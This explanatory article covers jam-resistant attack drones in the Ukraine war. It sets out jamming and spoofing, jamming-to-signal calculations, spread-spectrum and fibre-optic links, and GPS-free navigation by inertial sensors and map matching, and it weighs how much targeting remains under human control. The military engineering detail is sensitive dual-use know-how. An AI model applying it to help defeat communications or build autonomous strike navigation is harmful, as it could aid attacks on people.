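# Jam-resistant autonomous drones and human supervision: in the loop and on the loop

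## How drones are flown, and how jamming and spoofing stop them

A jam-resistant autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose onboard software can continue some or all of a mission after an enemy cuts its radio link or corrupts its satellite navigation. Armies want such aircraft because most small armed drones still depend on radio, which is easy to disrupt. The problem grew to its present scale after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, in a war where both sides fly thousands of drones a day and jam each other's. Each task moved from the pilot to the software makes a drone harder to stop by radio interference but may also leave people with less control over what it hits, so the engineering and the dispute over human supervision need to be considered together.

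Four kinds of drone matter most. The most common is the first-person-view (FPV) attack drone, a small, agile aircraft, usually with four rotors. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and flies it into the target. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians, puts Ukraine's output of FPV drones in 2025 at 4.5 million. A loitering munition flies to an area, circles while its operator or its software searches for a target, and dives on one when it is found. The best-known example is Russia's Lancet, which has hit dozens of Ukrainian artillery pieces. Long-range one-way attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 that Russia calls the Geran-2, are in effect cheap cruise missiles, and carry larger warheads over hundreds of kilometres to power stations, refineries and air bases.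 Interceptors attack other drones and cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each by Molloy's account, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars or more for an air-defence missile. These categories overlap (Molloy also describes FPV drones as miniature loitering munitions), but they do not all need the same signals, which matters for jamming.

Drones use up to three signals. The operator sends commands to the drone on one set of frequencies, and the drone sends video back on a separate channel, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). Together these two signals make up the link. The third signal comes from navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS; the general term for these systems is GNSS. An FPV pilot steers by eye, so the drone needs commands and video continuously but can manage without satellites. A basic Shahed has no pilot and follows a route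 stored before launch, so it doesn't need the link, but it relies on satellites to work out where it is. Loitering munitions often use all three signals. Interceptor pilots need the link, plus a radar crew on the ground to bring the drone close enough for them to see the target.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in stronger noise so that the receiver cannot use it. The effect depends on which signal is jammed. A drone that loses its commands falls back on whatever its maker programmed. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) lists hovering, flying home and landing as the usual responses of small civil drones; a drone with no such routine may crash. A drone that loses only its video link may still obey its pilot, but the pilot can no longer see where it is going. In one experiment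 collected in *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, jamming the video left the operator unable to steer a drone that was out of sight. In another, jamming GPS made the drone drift and disabled its return-home function. Jamming GPS as well as the command link can therefore stop a drone from flying home when it loses its commands.

Satellite signals are easy to interfere with. The satellites orbit at around 20,000 kilometres, and their signals are faint when they reach the ground, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) points out. A jammed receiver gives no position at all, and the navigation system can switch to another method, such as dead reckoning from motion sensors.

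Spoofing means sending false navigation signals that the receiver accepts as real, so that it computes a wrong position, speed or time. Unlike a jammed receiver, a spoofed one shows no obvious fault. It keeps producing plausible readings, and unless the software detects the deception, the drone flies to the wrong place. An FPV pilot with a good picture can steer by sight and may hardly notice, but a long-range drone with nobody watching its camera has no such check. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, reports that better Russian satellite antennas have made plain jamming less effective and pushed electronic warfare towards spoofing.

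Some writers also use "spoofing" for forged commands. A Ukrainian officer quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* uses it for messages that his unit sends to Russian drones in the operator's name. "Takeover" is a clearer name for this, because it is an attack on the control link. It also seems to be harder than jamming. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, judged Russian forces far more effective at broadband noise than at systematic deception of Ukrainian control links.

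### Why the link fails near the target

Whether noise drowns a command depends on how strongly each signal arrives at the drone. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance. The teaching slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* write out this law once for the radio and once for the jammer and divide one by the other. The wavelength and the gain of the receiving antenna cancel, since both signals arrive at the same receiver on the same frequency. If the operator and the jammer also have equal antennas and spread their power over the same bandwidth, very little is left:

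J/S = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

J/S is the jamming-to-signal ratio, and both distances are measured to the drone. If an operator's 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the power ratio is 10 and the squared distance ratio is 100. The jamming therefore arrives 1,000 times as strong as the command. This is 30 decibels, a decibel value being ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The jammer's greater power accounts for 10 decibels and its shorter distance for 20. The operator would need a 1,000-watt transmitter to match the jamming through power alone.

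The same sum shows how the link decays during a flight. Suppose the drone flies straight from its operator towards a target 11 kilometres away, with the 10-watt jammer standing beside the target:

| Drone to operator | Drone to jammer | J/S | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 9 km | 0.5 | −3 |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 km | 10 | 10 |
| 10 km | 1 km | 1,000 | 30 |
| 10.9 km | 0.1 km | about 119,000 | 51 |

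At zero decibels the two signals are equally strong, but not all receivers fail at that point. In the Academy's classroom example, a radio-guided missile responds until the wanted signal drops below 6 per cent of the jamming, a J/S of about 17, or 12 decibels. With that tolerance, the drone in the table would lose its commands a little over 6 kilometres out, nearly 5 kilometres short of the target. A more robust radio lets the drone get closer before it loses its commands, but the jamming grows stronger relative to the operator's signal with every metre of approach. Defenders put jammers beside the things they want to protect. The Christian Science Monitor described how jamming equipment once reserved for the most valuable weapons became common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

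The formula is idealised and, close to the ground, overstates how well the operator's signal competes with the jammer's. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in an electronic-warfare trade journal, uses a model in which the direct wave and its reflection off the earth partly cancel, so that power falls with the fourth power of distance. For antennas under five metres high, the article applies this model beyond roughly one kilometre. If the whole worked example followed this model, with operator and jammer antennas at equal heights, the ratio would be 100,000 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. The free-space case is a better approximation for a drone well above the ground, but becomes less accurate as the drone descends.

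The example also covers only the command link, which the drone receives. The ground station receives the video, so that is where a jammer must overpower the signal, as the textbook extract in GlobalSpec's *EW 102* explains. In the geometry above, the ground station is 10 kilometres from the drone and 11 from the jammer, so a jammer at the target has no distance advantage and must rely on transmitting more power. Even so, Schwennesen calls video an acute vulnerability for both sides, since nearly all FPV pilots steer by it.

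Terrain and buildings can cut a drone's radio link even without a jammer. Radio antennas at these frequencies need a more or less clear line between them, and a drone that dives on a vehicle or follows soldiers into a building loses that line behind trees, walls or a fold in the ground. Molloy's interviewees describe radio-controlled FPV drones losing their signal as soon as they enter a stairwell or a basement. A Ukrainian drone technician interviewed for the Pulitzer Center recalled two soldiers hiding in a pipe that a radio drone could not enter because it would have had to fly too low. A drone trailing a fibre-optic cable reached them. A jammer next to the target may still have a clear line to the drone after the distant operator has lost it. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last stretch of the flight, when aim matters most.

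### How many drones electronic warfare stops

No neutral party counts these losses. The figures come from the armies that are jamming or being jammed, and some count drones "suppressed", some count drones "lost", and others count drones that missed.

The most recent figure comes from Ukraine's 413th "Raid" Regiment, which said in summer 2026 that its operators had suppressed 696 Russian drones in 19 days, 646 of them FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. The unit is promoting its own work, and without the number of drones that got through, we can't calculate a success rate. But if the figure is even roughly right, jammers were still bringing down radio-controlled FPV drones in large numbers more than four years into the war. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare in Ukraine's Ground Forces, claims much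 more broadly in *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* that his branch neutralises over half of all Russian aerial targets. He has an obvious interest in a high figure and doesn't explain how it was counted.

It is hard to tell how many Shahed-type drones are lost to jamming and how many are shot down. Molloy gives an interception rate of 92 per cent for May 2026, without a breakdown by cause. *Drone Saturation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that Russia often lost more than 75 per cent of these drones in its campaign of 2024 and 2025, and that Ukraine, short of interceptors, increasingly used electronic warfare to make them less accurate. If a drone lands in a field because its position was wrong, one tally may count it as jammed and another as not shot down.

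Older numbers are now history, but they show how early the problem became severe:

- In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month. UAS Vision traced the figure to three unnamed Ukrainian officers. It covers losses from all causes, with Russian electronic warfare as a major contributor.
- In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, with jamming the main reason.
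- In late 2024 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that the share of Russian drones "lost" to electronic warfare had risen to 45 per cent over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency.

GMLRS rockets, which Ukraine fires from American-made launchers, help to isolate the navigation problem because they steer by satellite and motion sensors and have no pilot's link to cut. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports Ukrainian military data, given to RUSI, showing that successful hits fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. Improvements in Russian air defences over those years account for part of the fall, but electronic warfare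 played a significant role.

These figures don't give a single loss rate for 2026, and the mix of drones has changed too much since 2023 and 2024 to use the figures from those years instead. They do support the conclusion that jamming caused enough losses to make both armies spend money on alternatives. Jajcay (2025) wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 left him disillusioned, partly because standard models were so easy to jam. By July 2026, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) was describing autonomous attack drones as a routine threat to Russian supply lines.

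### The steps of an attack

"Autonomous" is a slippery word for such a drone, because an attack consists of several tasks and software may do some of them and not others. Five steps are enough to keep them apart:

| Step | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Navigate | Where the drone is and how it reaches the area |
| Find | Whether something that could be a target is there |
| Identify | What that thing is: a tank or a tractor, a soldier or a civilian |
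| Select | Whether to attack this particular thing |
| Engage | How to carry the attack through until impact or abort |

Engineers can automate each step while leaving the others to people. Ukraine's military intelligence service has documented a navigation system called Susanin on a recent Russian Geran-4. Susanin keeps the drone on its route by comparing camera images of the ground with stored reference images, but it plays no part in choosing what the drone will strike. The attacking aircraft doesn't have to find the target itself. Russian crews have long used one drone to locate Ukrainian guns and a Lancet to hit them, and radar crews find targets for interceptor pilots. Identification software can label an object and leave the decision to a person. A Ukrainian intelligence specialist told The Kyiv Independent that the recognition software on some Gerans resembles the software street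 cameras use to detect passers-by.

Jamming made engagement the most urgent step to automate. On some Gerans, a pilot picks the target through the camera, and onboard software then steers the drone into it even if the link drops. Ukrainian pilots also select the target themselves and let software guide the drone to it. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says his team could not have hit it without such guidance.

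The argument about supervision begins at selection, the step to which the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply. Kostiuk and colleagues found that front-line uses of AI were mostly narrow functions such as route correction, tracking and terminal guidance, while human operators kept the lethal decision. The intelligence specialist fears swarms in which every drone searches, chooses and strikes for itself. Software would then carry out all five steps.

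Jamming affects how long that restraint can last. If the pilot can see the target before the drone enters the jammed zone, a person can select it while the link still works, and the software only has to finish the flight. If the target comes into view only after the link has failed, a person can no longer choose it, so either the drone attacks nothing or its software selects the target.

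## Resisting jamming while keeping the operator connected

An army faces that choice only if the link fails, and engineers have several ways to keep it working without giving software any part in the attack. Most of them make the radio signal harder to jam or send it by a route that the jammer doesn't cover. Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link, and it has changed the war in Ukraine more than the other methods.

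### Spreading the signal

A jammer does the most harm when it puts all its power on the frequency the operator is using. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels many times a second, in an order that both compute from a shared secret key. An enemy without the key can spread its power thinly across every channel, or jam a few channels and spoil only part of the message, which error-correcting codes can often restore. A fast jammer can also try to detect each hop and follow it, but this works only if the radio stays on one channel long enough for the jammer to react.

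Direct-sequence spread spectrum occupies a wide band all the time. The transmitter multiplies the data by a fast pseudo-random code, which smears the signal over far more bandwidth than the data needs. The receiver applies the same code and so gathers the command back into a narrow band. Noise that doesn't match the code stays spread out, and a filter removes most of it. Engineers call the improvement processing gain:

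processing gain = bandwidth of the spread signal (in hertz) ÷ data rate (in bits per second)

If a command link carries 10,000 bits per second and the radio spreads them over 10 megahertz, the processing gain is 1,000, or 30 decibels. That equals the jammer's advantage in the earlier example, where the drone was 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer. With this gain, a receiver that could tolerate 12 decibels of jamming can tolerate 42. On the same flight, the drone would keep receiving commands until it was less than 300 metres from the jammer, instead of losing them when it was still nearly 5 kilometres away.

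Video gets much less processing gain because it carries much more data. At 5 million bits per second over the same 10 megahertz, the gain is only a factor of 2 (3 decibels). A jammer that can reach the ground station may therefore cut off the video while commands still get through.

### Shaping the antenna

A directional antenna sends or receives more strongly in one direction than in others. The operator can point one at the drone, and a drone flying towards a jammer can carry one that is most sensitive to the rear. In null steering, a processor adjusts the timing and strength of the outputs from several small antennas on the drone so that the jammer's waves cancel out while the operator's waves add up.

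An array of N antennas can cancel at most N − 1 separate jammers, and only if they lie in clearly different directions from the operator. It works well when the drone flies straight in, with the operator behind and the jammer ahead. It works less well when jammers surround the target or when the drone turns faster than the processor can adjust. The array also adds weight and cost to a drone that flies only once.

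### Relays, satellites and phone networks

A relay drone shortens the distance the operator's signal has to travel and can carry it over hills and trees. If a 1-watt relay flies 2 kilometres from the attack drone in the worked example, the jamming-to-signal ratio falls from 1,000 to 40. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) describes Russian forces using such repeaters to extend the reach of their attack drones. Their fixed-wing Molniya could fly up to about 50 kilometres, against 5 to 15 for a typical FPV drone. But the enemy can shoot down a relay, and every drone that depends on it then loses contact with its pilot.

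A mesh network reduces that dependence because each drone relays messages for the others, so traffic can go round a lost aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, which draws on the Ukrainian analyst Tatarigami, reports that Russia has mostly moved its heavier one-way attack drones to mesh radio, and argues that a jammer would have to block every node. That is true of the network as a whole, but a single drone diving at a defended target is cut off if noise overwhelms its receiver, even if the others can still communicate.

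Satellite links remove the limit on distance between pilot and drone. The terminal's antenna points at the sky, so it picks up noise from the ground only weakly. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* that a pilot could fly such a drone from a café in Kyiv. However, the pilot depends on the satellites' owner, who can cut the link. In February 2026 Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, disabled thousands of terminals that Russia had smuggled or stolen, including some that controlled Geran drones. Euromaidan Press says the shutdown sped up Russia's move to mesh radio.

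A drone can also carry a phone modem and use civilian base stations. This gives it long range wherever there is coverage, but coverage near the front is unreliable and the network may belong to the enemy, who can switch it off.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands travel down the fibre as pulses of light, and video comes back the same way. Radio noise can't enter the glass, so even a powerful jammer can't drown out the signal. The fibre adds negligible delay, since light takes about 0.15 milliseconds to cover 30 kilometres of it, far less than the delay from the camera and screen. Armies have used the same idea for decades in wire-guided missiles.

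Russia first used fibre-optic drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukraine's incursion into the Russian region of Kursk. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) links them to an unusual loss ratio there, with Ukraine losing 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia. Kursk was a favourable place to try the drones because Ukrainian supplies depended on one road, and the ratio doesn't separate losses to fibre-optic drones from losses to other Russian weapons. By the time Ukraine withdrew in March 2025, it had begun to copy the drones.

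Besides defeating jamming, the cable needs no line of sight, so crews can launch from low ground, where they are safer. Trees in the Serebryanske Forest once shielded Ukrainian vehicles from radio-controlled drones, but the Institute for the Study of War reports that fibre-optic drones made the forest roads dangerous. Radio detectors also cannot find a drone that has no radio transmitter. The drone can land beside a road and wait while its pilot watches for a vehicle over the cable.

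The main drawback of fibre-optic drones is weight. A spool of cable weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), which leaves less capacity for explosives and batteries. Russian fibre-optic drones reached about 7 kilometres in early spring 2025 and about 20 by summer. Most Ukrainian units operated at 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) said that some cables now extend to 50. The longer-range models of 2025 carried warheads of only 1.5 to 3 kilograms, enough to stop a car and injure the people inside.

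In 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокне*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade with the call sign Rishala says that fibre-optic drones fly lower and slower than radio-controlled ones and struggle to climb, so gun crews shoot many of them down on the way. The fibre can snag on trees or break, and soldiers still complain of spools that don't unwind properly.

Fibre has also become expensive. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that the price of good fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, partly because data centres need it too. The fibre for one drone with a 30-kilometre range can now cost nearly $1,000, compared with about $300 for a Starlink terminal.

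### How many drones use fibre

Nobody has a reliable count. Rishala points out that soldiers usually identify a fibre-optic drone only after destroying it or finding its cable.

Ukraine's armed forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025, according to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Molloy, in a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, puts Ukraine's use of all drones that year at more than 200,000 a month, or about 2.4 million in total. Fibre-optic drones would then make up roughly 15 per cent. The estimate is crude, since it compares deliveries with use and leaves out drones that volunteers and units bought for themselves. But Serhii Melnyk, a Ukrainian military analyst, gave Ukrainska Pravda a similar figure in January 2026, saying that fibre-optic drones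 made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front.

The share has probably risen a good deal since. By April 2026, less than four months into the year, the ministry had delivered over 92 per cent of the 2025 total, at nearly three times that year's monthly rate. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its figure can't be applied to all of them.

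Estimates for Russia vary more widely. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces put fibre-optic drones at 15 to 20 per cent of Russian FPV drones in mid-2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. For 2026, Tatarigami gives 60 per cent in certain key sectors, and a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region, quoted by Gwara Media (2026), gives 90 per cent for his area. Rishala, fighting near Dobropillia, still sees more radio-controlled drones than fibre-optic ones. A company commander interviewed in Фокус's *Вони економлять* thinks the Russians opposite him have only five or six fibre-optic drones a day and save them for ambushes. These last four accounts could all be accurate for the parts of the front they describe.

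Supply figures don't establish what share of Russian FPV drones use fibre-optic cable. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025) reports a Russian manufacturer's claim that Russia makes more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month. If Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day, as Euromaidan Press reports, that is about a sixth of its launches. Il Giornale's *Fibra ottica e software per i droni russi* cites an estimate by the Center for Defense Reforms, a Ukrainian think tank, that Russian FPV drones may have used up to 50 million kilometres of fibre in 2025. At 20 kilometres each, this would be enough for 2.5 million drones, or about two-thirds of a year's launches at the same pace. The true Russian share could be anywhere between the two. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) gives shares of 32 per cent for Ukraine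 and 24 per cent for Russia, but names no source.

### What the operator can still stop

While any of these links works, a person can choose the target, watch the approach and call off the attack. The links differ in how long they are likely to last once the drone is close to its target.

| Link | What the operator has in the last seconds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping or spread-spectrum radio | Picture and control, until the jamming becomes too strong | The jammer is too powerful or too near |
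| Directional or null-steering antennas | The same, for longer | Jammers outnumber the nulls, or one lies in the operator's direction |
| Relay or mesh | Picture and control, if a relay has a clear path to the diving drone | The enemy downs the relay or drowns the drone's receiver |
| Satellite | Picture and control, with a short delay | The provider ends the service, or the antenna loses its view of the sky |
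| Mobile phone | Picture and control within coverage, with a variable delay | Coverage runs out, or the owner shuts the network |
| Fibre-optic cable | Clear picture and almost immediate control until impact | The cable snags or breaks |

Even an imperfect link can greatly improve supervision. At 100 kilometres an hour, the unprotected drone in the worked example would fly for almost three minutes after losing its commands, but for only about ten seconds with 30 decibels of processing gain. A civilian could still walk into view in that time, but the operator would have seen nearly all of the approach. With an intact cable, the operator can turn the drone away until it is too close to the target to avoid hitting it.

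A pilot's control of the drone protects civilians only if the pilot uses it to avoid harming them. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio-warfare specialist, cited data from a medical facility near Pokrovsk in 2025 that attributed 70 per cent of injuries among soldiers and civilians to FPV attacks along roads.

### Does jamming make autonomy unavoidable?

The argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary depends on four premises: jamming cuts the link before the attack is over, no other link is available at an acceptable price, the army can neither abandon the mission nor carry it out with another weapon, and the software is good enough to do the remaining tasks. Even if all four hold, they justify automating only the tasks that remain when the link fails. That may be no more than terminal guidance, the onboard steering in the last part of the flight.

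For attacks within about 25 kilometres of the crew, the premise about other links is often false. Both armies responded to heavy jamming by buying huge numbers of fibre-optic drones, which leave every decision to the pilot. Rising fibre prices have made these drones less attractive, but autonomy is not the only alternative. UA.News reports that some manufacturers have gone back to wireless control or turned to Starlink. Cost and shortages still give armies a reason to prefer software, but they don't make it necessary.

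Large numbers of drones are harder to accommodate, because a cable connects each drone to a pilot but doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, described Russian drone troops growing from about 86,000 to more than 114,000 during 2026, according to 24 Канал. A Russian defence-industry source cited by the Institute for the Study of War claimed that new software lets one operator switch between several FPV drones while the others cruise. This reduces the number of pilots needed on the way to the target, but two drones that arrive within the same few seconds still need two pilots or some automation, even without jamming.

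Fast targets create a similar problem. Beskrestnov has warned that Russia's Geran-5 can reach 1,000 kilometres an hour while manoeuvring, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). At that speed it covers about 140 metres in half a second, so an interceptor pilot who reacts half a second late may miss by a wide margin. Even a perfect link doesn't shorten the pilot's reaction time, and a heavy spool of optical fibre would slow the interceptor down.

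The argument that jamming requires drones to choose their own targets is strongest at long range. No cable reaches a target 1,000 kilometres away, and a satellite or mesh link may fail on the way. But a person can select a fixed target, such as a refinery, before launch, so the drone only has to find its way there. A long-range hunt for moving targets is the only case in which the link is unreliable and nobody can choose the target in advance.

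Some crews give up the link on purpose. Beskrestnov reports that Russia has begun flying Lancet-type drones in complete radio silence until they attack, so that Ukrainian forces can't identify them early from their transmissions. He doesn't yet know how they navigate, but the possibilities include motion sensors, radio beacons and matching camera images to the terrain.

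## Navigating when satellite signals are jammed or faked

A drone that flies beyond the range of any communication link, or keeps radio silence, still has to know where it is. When jamming or spoofing takes away its satellite position, it can use sensors that measure its own motion, and cameras or laser scanners to compare its surroundings with a stored map. Most designs use both methods, because motion sensors work anywhere but become less accurate as the flight goes on, while map matching doesn't drift but fails where the ground has too few recognisable features or no longer looks like the map.

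### Inertial navigation

Inertial navigation starts from a known position and tracks every movement after that. Accelerometers measure how the drone speeds up or slows down, and gyroscopes measure how it turns. The flight computer adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. The method uses no outside signal, so an enemy has nothing to jam or fake. But the sensors' errors add up too, and *Inertial Error Propagation*, a column in the navigation magazine *Inside GNSS*, warns that the method can bridge an area of satellite interference only for a limited time.

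The simplest error is a constant bias b, meaning that the accelerometer always reads too high or too low by the same amount. After t seconds this gives:

velocity error = b × t

position error = ½ × b × t²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten. At 180 kilometres an hour it would have flown 30 kilometres by then, so it would reach the right district but not the right building. These figures treat the Earth as flat, but on flights of an hour or more, the changing direction of gravity makes the error swing back and forth instead of growing without limit. With this bias, the swing is still more than ten kilometres wide.

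Gyroscope errors are more dangerous, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy course text *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*. If the computer is wrong about which way is level, it mistakes part of gravity for a sideways acceleration. A tilt error of only 0.06 degrees produces the same false acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared. A constant gyroscope bias makes the tilt error grow, so the position error grows with the cube of time. This helps explain why Woodman's *An introduction to inertial navigation* (2007) found an average position error of more than 150 metres after one minute in a simple system of small sensors, although such sensors have improved since.

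*Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation* (2026) describes fibre-optic and ring-laser gyroscopes as stable enough for long journeys but too large, power-hungry and expensive for wide use. The small chip sensors in cheap vehicles accumulate errors quickly, and the paper proposes combining a large array of them so that their errors average out. Averaging can't remove an error that all the sensors share, such as one caused by heat. A cheap drone can therefore cross a narrow jammed zone on inertial navigation, but on an hour's flight it needs another way to correct its position.

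### Visual odometry

A camera can slow the drift. In visual odometry, software picks out distinctive points in one picture, such as the corner of a roof, finds them in the next picture and works out how the camera moved between the two. With a single camera, a short movement over nearby ground looks the same as a long one over distant ground, so motion sensors supply the scale. Engineers call this combination visual-inertial odometry.

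Each step still contains a small error, and the errors accumulate along the route. A survey drone can correct some of them when it recognises a place it has already flown over. A one-way attack drone never returns to the same place, so it can't use this correction.

The method also needs fixed points on the ground that the camera can follow. Darkness and fog hide them, and open water, fresh snow and uniform crops offer few. In *NGPS*, Sharma (2026) measured the effect on a six-rotor drone over five flights of roughly one to three kilometres. With visual-inertial odometry alone, the root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large errors more weight) was 8 metres over city rooftops and 15 metres over farmland. Sharma also cites earlier flights by another group, in which the same kind of odometry was 56 metres out on one flight and lost track completely on another.

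### Matching the view to a map

To stop the error from growing, the drone needs an occasional position fix that doesn't depend on its earlier position estimates. Sharma's drone carried a satellite image of the area. Once or twice a second, its software used the last position and the current speed to predict which part of the image showed the ground below. It looked for distinctive points that appeared in both that patch and the camera picture, then computed the shift, rotation and change of scale needed to align the two. This gave the drone's position on the map.

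Matching succeeded 87 per cent of the time. With these position fixes, the error over all five flights fell from 10.4 metres to 2.9. The system did worst at 150 metres above the ground, where the camera covered a wider area in less detail. At that height, matching failed more than a fifth of the time and the error rose to 6 metres. Below about 40 metres, the drone's view no longer resembles a satellite image closely enough for matching. Out-of-date satellite images also cause failures. The results may not hold for an attack drone, because the test drone flew at only 2 to 4 metres per second, while an FPV drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres per second.

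The software searches only near the predicted position, so it may never find the drone's true position if the prediction is far off. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes a method that requires only that the drone be within several kilometres of a known point. Its software identifies buildings in the camera images and joins neighbouring ones into triangles. It describes each triangle by its angles, its size and the shapes of the buildings at its corners, then searches a public database of building outlines for similar triangles. Each match gives a possible position, and the correct matches cluster in one place among scattered false ones.

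On seven real flights in the Denver area, at about 100 metres above the ground, the method found the drone every time in search areas of 113 and 254 square kilometres. It found the drone on five of the seven flights when the search area was 452 square kilometres and held up to 277,000 buildings. Two older methods never found it in the two larger areas. The final errors ranged from 4 to 41 metres, and Terlizzi and Fathian counted anything under 100 metres as a success. In the smallest area, the software needed 49 selected pictures on average before its estimate settled, which could take up to four minutes of flight.

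The errors tended to be larger where buildings were sparse or evenly spaced. On a flight several days after snowfall, the software mistook patches of leftover snow for buildings and took longer to find the right location. Missing or misplaced outlines in the database also make the method less reliable, which matters in a war because shelling can destroy buildings faster than anyone updates the map.

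Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SASGeo*, propose using roads, railways, waterways and field boundaries as well, since these change less than the ground's appearance, which varies with season, light and viewing angle. In 220 synthetic trials, software that compared the arrangement of such features ranked the right place first about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for software that used one overall description of each scene. No drone flew in these trials, so they support matching layouts but don't establish how well it works in the air.

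Both sides in Ukraine already use some form of map matching. Russia has the Susanin system, and Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar one for drones that strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry, which has an interest in presenting the programme as a success, gave no figures for how accurate the matching is or how often it fails.

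### Combining the sources

A drone with several imperfect sources of position has to decide how far to trust each one. Most autopilots use some version of the Kalman filter, which repeats a short cycle. It predicts the drone's position from its motion, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. In one direction the rule is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

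K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, where variance is the square of the typical error. When the prediction is much less accurate than the measurement, K is close to 1 and the filter's estimate is close to the measurement. In the opposite case, K is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the prediction.

Sharma's system sets R separately for each map fix, based on how many of the matched points agree with one another, how closely they line up and the matching software's confidence score. It assigns a typical error of 1.25 metres to the best matches and 10 metres to the worst. Suppose the drone's prediction has a typical error of 5 metres, and a map fix places the drone 10 metres from its predicted position. K is 0.94 for the best matches, which moves the estimate 9.4 metres towards the fix, and 0.2 for the worst, which moves it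 2 metres. Adjusting R in this way cut the overall error by 11 per cent, and the error over farmland by 20 per cent, compared with giving every fix the same weight.

When image matching fails, the drone relies on odometry until the next match, which works for short gaps. But visual odometry and image matching often use the same camera, so fog or darkness can disable both at once and leave the drone with only its motion sensors.

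### The SPRIN-D flights

Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND) set a harder test in September 2024. Nine teams brought drones to a disused airbase at Erding in Bavaria to fly a 9-kilometre course without satellite navigation or a pilot. The course had 27 waypoints, according to SPRIND's *Pioneers of the Skies* (2024), and the organisers added water, fog and smoke. Fly4Future, a spin-off of the Czech Technical University in Prague, won.

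*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning design. The rules forbade reconnaissance flights and kept the drones below 25 metres, where roofs, walls and trees look very different from how they appear in satellite images. The teams received the waypoints on a printed map half an hour before the final mission. The Czech team matched heights instead of pictures. A laser scanner measured the drone's surroundings, and the software kept only places where the height changed abruptly by more than 5 metres, mostly the edges of buildings and trees. It then searched for the same pattern of edges in a height map made from public survey data.

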